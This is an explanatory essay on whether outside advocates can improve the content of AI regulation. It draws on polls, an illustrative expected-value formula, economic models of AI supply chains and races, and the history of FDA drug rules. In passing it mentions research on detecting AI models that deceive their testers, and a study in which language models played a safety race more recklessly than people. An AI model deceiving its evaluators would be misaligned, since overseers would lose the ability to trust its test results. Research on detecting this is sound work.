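# Can AI regulation be steered toward good rules rather than simply more rules?

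## The dispute and what would settle it

AI regulation means the laws, agency rules and court decisions that govern how companies build, test and sell AI. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to regulate it. Others share the fear but expect governments to write bad rules, and doubt that political pressure does much except add more of them. The two camps disagree about whether outsiders, such as researchers, advocacy groups and voters, can improve the content of the rules or only affect their number.

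### An exchange in February 2023

The disagreement appeared in brief in the comments under Zach Stein-Perlman's *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (2023), a short post for the research group AI Impacts. The post discussed the Monmouth University Poll (2023), in which interviewers telephoned 805 American adults in late January and asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Fifty-five per cent were in favour and 41% against, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. Support was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. Stein-Perlman warned that public support would not come close to guaranteeing a good response from government. But he argued that people already cared enough about AI, so the main challenge was to help the relevant actors believe true things and take good actions.

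A commenter objected that regulation had been counterproductive in most other fields and would probably be worse in AI, where it could, among other things, drive safety researchers out. Stein-Perlman answered that he had not called for regulation. He thought some possible rules would be good and others bad, and he endorsed trying to nudge regulation to be better than the default. The commenter asked how anyone could do that without nudging for more regulation. Stein-Perlman replied that the obvious answer was to fight bad regulation, but added that he had not yet looked into ways of improving rules. The commenter objected that "fight bad regulation" described a property a solution should have, not a solution. Given governments' record, the commenter thought it made far more sense to help them take no action, and compared pushing for political action with no plan to steer it to pushing AI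 forward with no plan to keep it safe.

The commenter claims that governments, left to themselves, write bad rules, and that nobody can improve those rules without also making them more likely. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Someone could accept that governments write bad rules and still think that a well-informed group can get a harmful clause removed from a bill. The commenter partly conceded this, saying that one could perhaps lobby against particular destructive policies.

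### Terms

*Steering* means changing what rules say or how officials apply them, rather than how many there are. The *amount* of regulation is how likely or extensive it is, and its *direction* is how good or bad its content is. *Default regulation* is what a government would adopt without the intervention under discussion. People who call only for "AI regulation" are trying to increase its amount, while people who ask to add or remove a particular audit requirement are trying to change its direction and may also change its amount.

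A rule *backfires* when it leaves the outcome it was meant to improve worse than it would be without the rule. A safety law that makes AI slightly safer at enormous expense may be a bad law, but it has not backfired. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety rule that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both companies raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation. This result doesn't show how often real legislatures make the mistake, but it does show why the direction of regulation deserves attention apart from its amount, since a legislature could adopt either approach in the name of AI safety.

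*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. *Capabilities research* is work on making AI systems able to do more. Scientists do not know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current alignment research has the more modest aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

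The 2023 commenter allowed that the other side had one respectable argument, that regulation would give people working on safety more time if it slowed capabilities research without greatly hampering alignment research. Whether a law can do that depends partly on what alignment is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common conception under which an AI is aligned when it reliably does the tasks that people give it. On that conception, aligning a system means making it better at tasks, so a rule that slows capabilities work would slow much alignment work too. Research on detecting models that deceive their testers is easier to separate from capabilities work, and a rule could in principle exempt it.

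### What counts as a good outcome

People who agree about the facts can still disagree about a rule because they want different things from it. They may want fewer catastrophes, for society to keep the benefits of AI, or for researchers to remain free to study dangerous systems. A mandatory six-month test before release might help prevent catastrophes but delay a useful medical tool, and it could help or hurt outside researchers depending on who gets to run the test.

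The American public leans toward caution. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer such rules. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 57% do expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research, although only 17% expect its overall effect on the country to be positive. The essay *Radical Optionality* disputes that safety and progress have to compete. It recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while the government builds up the information and legal authority to regulate competently later. Some measures probably do avoid a conflict between safety and progress, but Gallup's question is still fair to ask about the others.

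### What happens when nobody acts

"No action" leaves open what rules AI companies will face. If Congress passes nothing, the ordinary law of negligence, fraud and contract still applies to them, as does every existing AI law. Judges will also keep deciding cases and the executive will keep using its current powers.

The United States spent most of 2026 in this condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November: an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Colorado rewrote its own AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to a trade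 association's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. If he is right, blocking action in Congress may produce more regulation in total, written by fifty state legislatures.

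Anyone who advises inaction therefore has to say who should not act, and has to compare a proposed rule with whatever would otherwise govern AI rather than with having no legislation at all.

### The question as arithmetic

A simple formula makes the disagreement more exact. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a rule has probability *q* of passing. Let *v* be its average value if it passes, on a scale where zero is the world in which it fails and existing law carries on. A harmful rule has a negative *v*. Before anyone intervenes, the expected value is *qv*. Advocacy changes the probability by *dq* and the value by *dv*, so it changes expected value by

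(*q* + *dq*)(*v* + *dv*) − *qv* = *q*·*dv* + *dq*·(*v* + *dv*)

On the right-hand side, *q*·*dv* is the gain from improving a rule that might have passed anyway. The rest is the effect of amount, which is the added chance that the rule passes multiplied by the value of the improved rule. That part is a loss if the improved rule is still harmful.

Suppose advocates can improve a bad rule by 4 points, from *v* = −10 to −6, which is still bad. If the rule already has a high chance of passing, *q* = 0.8, and the campaign adds 0.05, expected value rises from −8 to −5.1. If the rule has only a 0.2 chance and the campaign adds 0.3 by drawing attention to the subject and lending the bill respectable supporters, expected value falls from −2 to −3. In the second case the campaign makes the world worse, even though it improves the text by the same amount.

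The table adds some other strategies against the same rule.

| Strategy (*v* = −10 throughout) | *q* | *dq* | *dv* | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a likely rule | 0.8 | +0.05 | +4 | −8 | −5.1 |
| Steer an unlikely rule, making it much likelier | 0.2 | +0.3 | +4 | −2 | −3 |
| Steer an unlikely rule, with little effect on its chances | 0.2 | +0.05 | +4 | −2 | −1.5 |
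| Support regulation in general | 0.8 | +0.05 | 0 | −8 | −8.5 |
| Oppose the rule outright | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0 | −8 | −5.1 |

Steering is worth most when regulation is likely anyway. If the campaign doesn't affect the rule's chances, the same 4-point improvement is worth 3.2 when *q* is 0.8 but only 0.8 when *q* is 0.2. The campaign can also do less harm by raising the chances of a rule that is already likely. With these numbers, when *q* is above 0.6, the campaign leaves its advocates better off even if it makes the rule certain.

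The bottom row shows the 2023 commenter's preference, which is coherent. To do as much good as the steering campaign in the top row, opponents would have to lower the rule's chances from 80% to 51%. Whether that is easier than improving the text by 4 points depends on politics, not algebra. General support does harm here only because *v* is negative. Someone who expects governments to write good rules should want more of them, and can reasonably regard much of the concern about steering as a distraction.

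A better text also doesn't always have a higher chance of passage. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI models, would in its original form have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, and that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who has not signed on to the changes. For anyone who prefers the new version, *dv* is positive, but losing the Republican co-author under a Republican president plausibly makes *dq* negative. Improvement and amount may well move in opposite directions here, rather than rising together as the commenter assumed.

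### How likely is regulation?

Opinion polls are the usual evidence that *q* is high, but they should be read with care. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put a question very similar to Monmouth's to an online sample and estimated that 70% of American adults favoured FDA-style regulation and 21% opposed it. Support was 15 points higher than Monmouth had found three months earlier. The polls differed much more on whether AI would do more good than harm, which 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected, compared with 48% in the later survey. Rethink Priorities could not identify the cause, but noted that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may bring hostile machines to mind. When answers are this sensitive to wording, a single percentage is a weak guide to what voters will support once an actual bill faces opposition.

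The later figures are harder to dismiss. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. After the November midterms, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also warned that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. So some further AI regulation in the United States looks likely, but any particular federal bill may have little chance of passing. An advocate who wants to improve a proposed ban on superintelligence could therefore be in the table's losing case even though the country as a whole is in the winning one.

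Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) reached the practical lesson without the algebra. He argued that substantial regulation would probably come whatever people worried about AI risk did, so they should work on making it thoughtful and well targeted. In a later comment, he said that his main target was public advocacy for AI safety and that he supported the people trying to ground policy in good evidence. But his post also gave a probability of 60 to 90% that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. If default regulation will be that good, *v* may be positive, in which case public advocacy that merely raises *q* also does some good. The case against such advocacy rests on his other expectation, that legislators will act hastily on inaccurate ideas of the risk. Those who agree with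 Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that government involvement will probably worsen the most dangerous parts of AI would set *v* lower still.

These polls provide little evidence about *v*. Monmouth's respondents approved of an agency resembling the FDA, but Monmouth didn't ask them what the agency should require.

Economic theory, formal models, measured results of past regulation, field studies of data and algorithm rules, and documented effects of rules on alignment research all inform *v*. Historical cases in which outsiders redirected a rule inform *dv* and *dq*. The AI laws of 2024 to 2026 inform *dv*, *dq* and *q*.

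## What theories of regulation and formal models predict

Economists have long argued that rules tend to miss their aims even when the people who write them are intelligent and act in good faith. If they are right, the 2023 commenter's low opinion of default regulation has some basis in theory. Formal models of AI companies are newer, and their results are more mixed. In some, a safety rule lowers safety, but a modest change to the rule or to an assumption reverses the result.

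### Organised interests

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mostly benefits them. His argument starts from the difficulty of organising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would move $100 million a year from 50 million consumers to five companies. Each consumer loses $2, too little to justify spending an hour reading the bill. Each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists, lawyers and expert witnesses, so legislators hear mostly from the companies. This is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry or other organised interest bends a rule or agency to its own benefit. A captured rule can be strict. In occupational licensing, one of Stigler's main examples, people already in a trade gain from strict rules that keep newcomers out.

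Such rules still need public support, and Bruce Yandle explained where it comes from in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the same laws because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that made the bootleggers money. The bootleggers cared more about the details, because they profited from a ban on selling but would have been ruined by an effective ban on drinking.

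Yandle's account is easily applied to AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a new agency to license advanced AI systems. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, pointed out that companies supporting licences may also profit from them, and that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. On Yandle's account, the Baptists who most help such companies are safety campaigners who demand licensing but never read the licence conditions.

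But a company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars often allege capture on thin evidence. They asked accusers to say what the public interest required, and to show that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the move. Altman's testimony alone isn't enough to establish any of this. Carpenter and Moss also stressed that an industry can use its influence to weaken a rule, in which case repeal would only weaken regulation further.

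Capture theory is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can steer regulation. If Stigler is right, organised groups change the content of rules all the time. It is less clear whether people worried about AI risk can organise well enough to do the same, because the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are spread across almost everyone.

### Risk compensation

A rule can also fail because people change their behaviour in response to it. A driver with a seat belt has less to fear from a crash, so he may drive faster. Sam Peltzman proposed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He concluded that American safety standards had saved lives inside cars, but that additional pedestrian deaths and accidents had roughly offset this benefit.

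The logic shows that some offset is possible, but not how large it is. If a device cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20%, requiring it increases deaths only if crashes rise by more than 25%. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat-belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless.

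An AI equivalent might be a clinic that stops checking a diagnostic model's answers once the model has passed an official test. Researchers would need to measure whether clinics do this and how much less they check. The theory does give a reason to worry most about rules that increase people's confidence in a product more than they increase its safety.

### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, customers and other technologies depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Advocates who want to shape AI law have the most influence when they are most likely to be wrong about what the law should require.

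Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In legislation this might mean a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, or a trigger rule, which imposes a duty only once a stated event or test result occurs. Capture theory suggests that companies that profit from a rule will lobby to renew it, so a rule designed to be easy to correct may still be hard to correct in practice.

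### The regulatory alignment problem

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a longer article by the Stanford team that wrote the 2023 brief, applies such concerns to specific proposals. It describes a "regulatory alignment problem", analogous to misaligned AI, as the gap between what society wants from a rule and what the rule brings about. The problem has two parts.

*Regulatory mismatch* arises when a rule does not fit the harm it is supposed to reduce. Under American guidance on employment discrimination, hiring a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate is a warning sign. If an employer programs a hiring algorithm to hit that figure exactly, the result can be something like a quota, which discrimination law disfavours. Guha and colleagues also argue that a government worried about AI-assisted bioweapons might do better to tighten the rules for laboratories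 that synthesise pathogens. They supported this by showing that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those chatbots had given students in 2023. That comparison weakens as models improve, but making a bioweapon would still require a laboratory.

*Value conflict* arises when a rule serves one aim at the expense of another. For example, an agency needs to know people's race to check whether an algorithm treats racial groups differently. Privacy rules under which agencies must collect as little data as possible have left some American agencies unable to carry out equity assessments required by law.

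The article finds both kinds of trouble in all four of the tools that legislators most often propose.

| Tool | What it requires | Main obstacles | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies tell the public about a system's data, design or performance | Some information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need expertise to check the rest | Disproportionate burdens on some companies |
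| Registration | Companies give the government information about their systems | The criteria may not track risk, and companies may evade them | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing | Companies get approval before building or releasing a system | One standard has to fit a model with many uses, and an agency has to supervise it | Protection for incumbents, less safety research |
| Auditing | Auditors check that a system meets a law or standard | Experts disagree on the criteria, and auditors may lack independence | High costs, heaviest for small companies |

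If registration is required only for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a company might evade it by training several models below that threshold and combining their outputs. Guha and colleagues criticize licensing most strongly, because they think it would take months or years to set up and could impede useful safety research.

They view auditing more favorably, provided that the government oversees the auditors. Their model is the board that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Researchers have found that its inspections improve audits, yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. That figure could be a sign of failure or evidence that inspectors are finally looking for deficiencies. The team also recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, which would need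 few staff and would give the government information that only companies now have.

The obstacles in the table are reasons to expect trouble, but the article doesn't measure how often they lead to failure. It supports the view that a rule's content matters a great deal, since the team that criticises licensing also names cheaper and better-targeted alternatives. It is less useful for judging whether anyone could get those alternatives enacted, because it deliberately doesn't consider what Congress would pass.

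### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

The two companies in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, are a *generalist*, which builds the AI, and a *specialist*, which adapts it. Their product has two attributes, safety and performance, and both start at zero. Events then happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both, with strict penalties for falling short.
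2. The companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to raise safety and performance to some level.
4. The specialist pays to raise them further.
5. The product earns more revenue the better it is, and the companies divide it as agreed.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. Costs are quadratic, so doubling an improvement quadruples its price.

The simplest version leaves out performance and sets every constant to one. Let *g* be the safety level that the generalist reaches and *t* the final level after the specialist's work. Revenue is *t*. If the companies split it equally, their profits are:

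generalist: *t*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *t*/2 − (*t* − *g*)²

With no rule, the specialist improves safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. It adds 0.25, whatever level it started from. The generalist can count on this addition, makes the same calculation and also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 3/16, or about 0.188.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule changes what happens if the generalist does no safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped, and revenue would have halved. With the rule, the specialist must reach 0.49. It complies because it still makes a profit of 0.005, and quitting would earn it nothing. The generalist then earns 0.245 without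 spending anything on safety, which is more than the 0.188 it earned before. So it stops investing in safety, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

With these numbers, the generalist gains by withdrawing if the minimum is above 0.375 and does better to carry on as before if it is below. Between 0.375 and 0.5, a lower minimum does more damage, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety, because compliance alone makes the product safer than it was.

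When Laufer and colleagues analyze this example, they let the companies renegotiate the revenue split. The generalist's share rises to about 88% and it now does some safety work, while the specialist's profit falls to zero, but final safety is still 0.49. They also prove that in this one-attribute game, for any split that leaves both companies with some revenue, some weak minimum on the specialist backfires.

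The next table compares several rules with the split fixed at one half. The first and last rows are the paper's own results, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
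| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict safety minimum for the specialist alone makes the product much safer, but the generalist takes all the profit. A minimum for the generalist alone improves safety less, and the generalist pays for it. With suitable minimums for both, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without regulation.

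Companies gain from a rule that forces them to spend more because each one's safety work also earns money for the other, so without the rule each does less than would be best for the pair. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. Once the generalist has raised safety to 0.5, the specialist earns 0.313 by adding its usual 0.25 and only 0.25 by keeping its promise. The generalist foresees this and never makes the deal. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some real companies ask for regulation, and it is a more innocent explanation than Yandle's.

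Regulation can still backfire when the model includes performance again. In a simulation of 49,686 games, this happened when the minimum safety standard was slightly below the level of safety reached without regulation and applied mainly to the specialist. In the games where the standard applied only to the specialist, the generalist tended to invest in performance and leave safety to the specialist.

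This model predicts a backfire when governments regulate the uses of AI weakly and leave the underlying AI models alone. Many people favor regulating only the uses. If lobbyists persuaded a legislature to delete the developers' duties from a bill and keep modest ones for the businesses that adapt their models, the result might look like a milder version of the same bill but turn out to be harmful.

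### A newer model without the backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain but reaches a different result. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the costs of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, a minimum safety level for the firms' products never reduces total investment in safety.

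Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's stylised quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas in the two models also differ in how downstream firms respond to the provider's safety investment. Without regulation, Laufer's specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, while each of Tsoy's firms has a safety target and makes up any shortfall. A legal minimum therefore changes the generalist's situation in Laufer's model, because the specialist must now make up any shortfall below that minimum. Tsoy's firms already do so up to their target, so a lower minimum changes nothing. A minimum above the target makes the provider invest at least as much as before.

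So whether regulation backfires depends on how companies that adapt AI models respond when a developer cuts back on safety, and neither paper has data on that. A hospital supplier with a reputation to protect may well aim for a particular level of safety, while a small company building on somebody else's model may do a fixed amount of testing and accept the result.

The two papers agree about the provider, the company at the top of the chain. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the whole industry, because it has to share the gains with its customers. A moderate safety minimum for the provider can then raise safety and help the industry. But very strict rules can drive the provider out of the market or deter firms from using AI at all.

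### When regulating a race helps

Both supply-chain models leave out competition to reach a breakthrough first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race between AI developers for a large final prize. A safe team pays for precautions. An unsafe team moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has won. Teams can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Over time, teams imitate whichever strategy earns more.

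When the prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, two short calculations give the main result. Count the whole prize, won at normal speed, as 1. If both teams are safe, each can expect 1/2. If both are unsafe, each can expect *s*(1 − *p*)/2, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Safety is better for the pair when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Whether teams will choose safety is another matter. A safe team gets 1/2 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets *s*(1 − *p*) against a safe rival, since it takes the whole prize, and *s*(1 − *p*)/2 against an unsafe one. Adding up each side, safety spreads through the population when

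*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that teams choose safety without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off developing safely but race unsafely anyway, so a rule that enforces safety helps. Below 33%, unsafe development is the better outcome in the model, so enforcing safety reduces welfare.

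When more than two teams race for a nearby prize, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, because a single reckless team can win. When the prize is far off, teams depend on their ordinary earnings and are sometimes more cautious than is ideal in the model, in which case less monitoring would raise welfare. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know roughly how close the prize is and how risky the shortcuts are, but Collingridge's argument suggests that regulators don't have this information.

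The 33% threshold is doubtful, since few people would let a company take a 30% chance of disaster to finish sooner. The gamble is worthwhile in the model because welfare is measured by what the racing teams earn. A version in which disasters also hurt rival teams gives the same result for a nearby prize, but it still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster also harms outsiders *h* times as much as it harms the team, an assumption that is not in the paper, the first threshold becomes (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). With *h* = 9, it falls from 33% to about 3%. Regulation then helps when the risk of disaster is between about 3% and 78%, a much wider range than the published thresholds suggest.

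Later work has tested how players behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Raising the risk of disaster had a smaller effect that was not clearly different from zero in the regressions. This suggests a regulator might do more by assuring each company that its rivals are complying than by warning it of the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in a race of this type and found that their policies were more extreme than people's. In that game, the unsafe choice always earns more in the current round, but it adds to a risk that accumulates and does its harm later.

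These models are still simple games. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models of AI development mostly assume that the winner takes everything and neglect the social setting. Real companies can share safety benchmarks, test one another's models or agree in advance to share exceptional profits, and any of these would make the race less intense.

### Costs and enforcement

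None of these models uses costs estimated from real companies' accounts, and the disagreement between Laufer and Tsoy shows how much the results can depend on those costs. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks. The models are useful for seeing how a plausible rule might backfire, but not for estimating how often real rules do.

They also tend to take enforcement for granted. Tsoy assumes that it is perfect, and in Laufer's model the penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the law. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a game in which regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. Punishing a developer lowers the regulator's payoff, and the government rewards regulators for catching offenders. If the reward is too small, a self-interested regulator will be lenient. Real agencies also have difficulty finding people who could recognise a violation. In 2023, Guha and colleagues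 reported that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work for government.

The best rule in the second table sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, but the specialist earns 0.063 more if it ignores its minimum. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, only a fine above 0.625, twice its profit, would deter it. If the fine is smaller and the generalist obeys, final safety is 0.75 instead of 1. The generalist then earns less than it did with no regulation, and has good reason to lobby for repeal.

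## Measured results of regulation in medicine, energy and the environment

The 2023 commenter claimed that regulation had been counterproductive in most other fields. To test that claim, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a given rule. They may project an earlier trend forward, look at a country that had no such rule, or compare places that one law treated differently. Critics usually dispute the choice of comparison rather than the calculations based on it.

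### Drug approval

From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They could go ahead unless the agency objected within a fixed time. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on complaints that companies were charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His proposals might well have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe.

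Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law because she thought the company's tests were inadequate. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs as experiments, with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Women who took it gave birth to ten children with deformities. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

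The 1962 amendments dealt with this problem by giving the FDA control over tests on people. They also removed the time limit on the agency's decision and required companies to prove that a drug worked, which was Kefauver's concern. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who believed that thalidomide would have reached the market even under the new law. Public alarm about safety got the law passed, but much of its content came from a campaign about prices and useless drugs.

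Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient never sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, he measured how earlier introductions had varied with the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs, then projected that relationship forward. This gave 41 a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

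The missing drugs do not appear to have been useless, so the fall in numbers probably did harm. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better, but drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 held 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from new drugs, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions about pre-1962 drugs, the law prevented at most $150 million a year in waste, and probably less than half of that. Its net effect resembled a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

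The projection is the weak point because the shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious, whatever the law required. Better toxicology would have made testing more expensive anyway.

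Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies had the same science and had lived through the same disaster, but until 1971 their government required only a safety review. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The American figures alone would have suggested a sixfold increase. The estimate of a doubling is probably too low, since British companies also wanted to sell in America and had to meet the American rules.

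An FDA review also provides better evidence of waste than Peltzman found. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the 1962 law required the agency to re-examine the drugs it had approved for safety alone. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reports that by 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use. It judged more than 1,000 others ineffective.

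Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. Before 1962, companies launched about 300 combinations and duplicates of existing drugs a year, and medical experts were especially critical of the combinations. Peltzman mostly left these products out and assumed they had no net value to patients. The FDA's tally gives a product nobody bought the same weight as a bestseller. Peltzman's own data also suggest some improvement. The American Medical Association's evaluations cast doubt on 16 of 80 new chemical entities from 1960 to 1962, but on only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970.

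William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting useful drugs early than it had lost from side effects. His argument included practolol, a heart medicine that was available to British patients but not to Americans. In the mid-1970s British doctors found that it could seriously damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell may still have been right about the net benefit, but practolol shows that a few more years of data can change this kind of comparison.

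Some of the American delay had little to do with the text of the law. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block heart medicines. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers began to remove this obstacle, and in 1974 Wardell told a Senate hearing that the FDA had improved markedly. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the American supply of blood-pressure drugs later came closer to that of other countries. Critics and managers had steered regulation by changing how officials applied an unchanged statute, with almost no effect on the amount of regulation.

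The incentives behind the delay are harder to change. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and, as far as he could discover, none on its failure to approve one. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to answer to Congress, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug seldom know it exists. A licensing agency for AI would probably face the same pressure to delay approvals.

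In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and Sun put the value of the faster reviews to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest benefit and the highest cost leave a gain of $1.4 billion. The safety cost is an upper limit because it includes harm from drugs that might also have passed a slower review. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) made the same comparison in years of life and found that patients had gained well over 100,000 and lost at most about 56,000.

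The deadlines may have been the worst part of the reform. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that companies were several times as likely to withdraw a drug for safety reasons if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before its deadline. FDA staff disputed some of the paper's data. If the finding is right, Congress could have kept most of the reform's benefit by paying for more reviewers and making the deadlines less rigid.

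*Peltzman Revisited* reports gains from two later cases of looser regulation. After a 2017 law lowered barriers to generic drugs, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The benefit to consumers outweighed the harm from discouraging innovation. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 also had very large net benefits.

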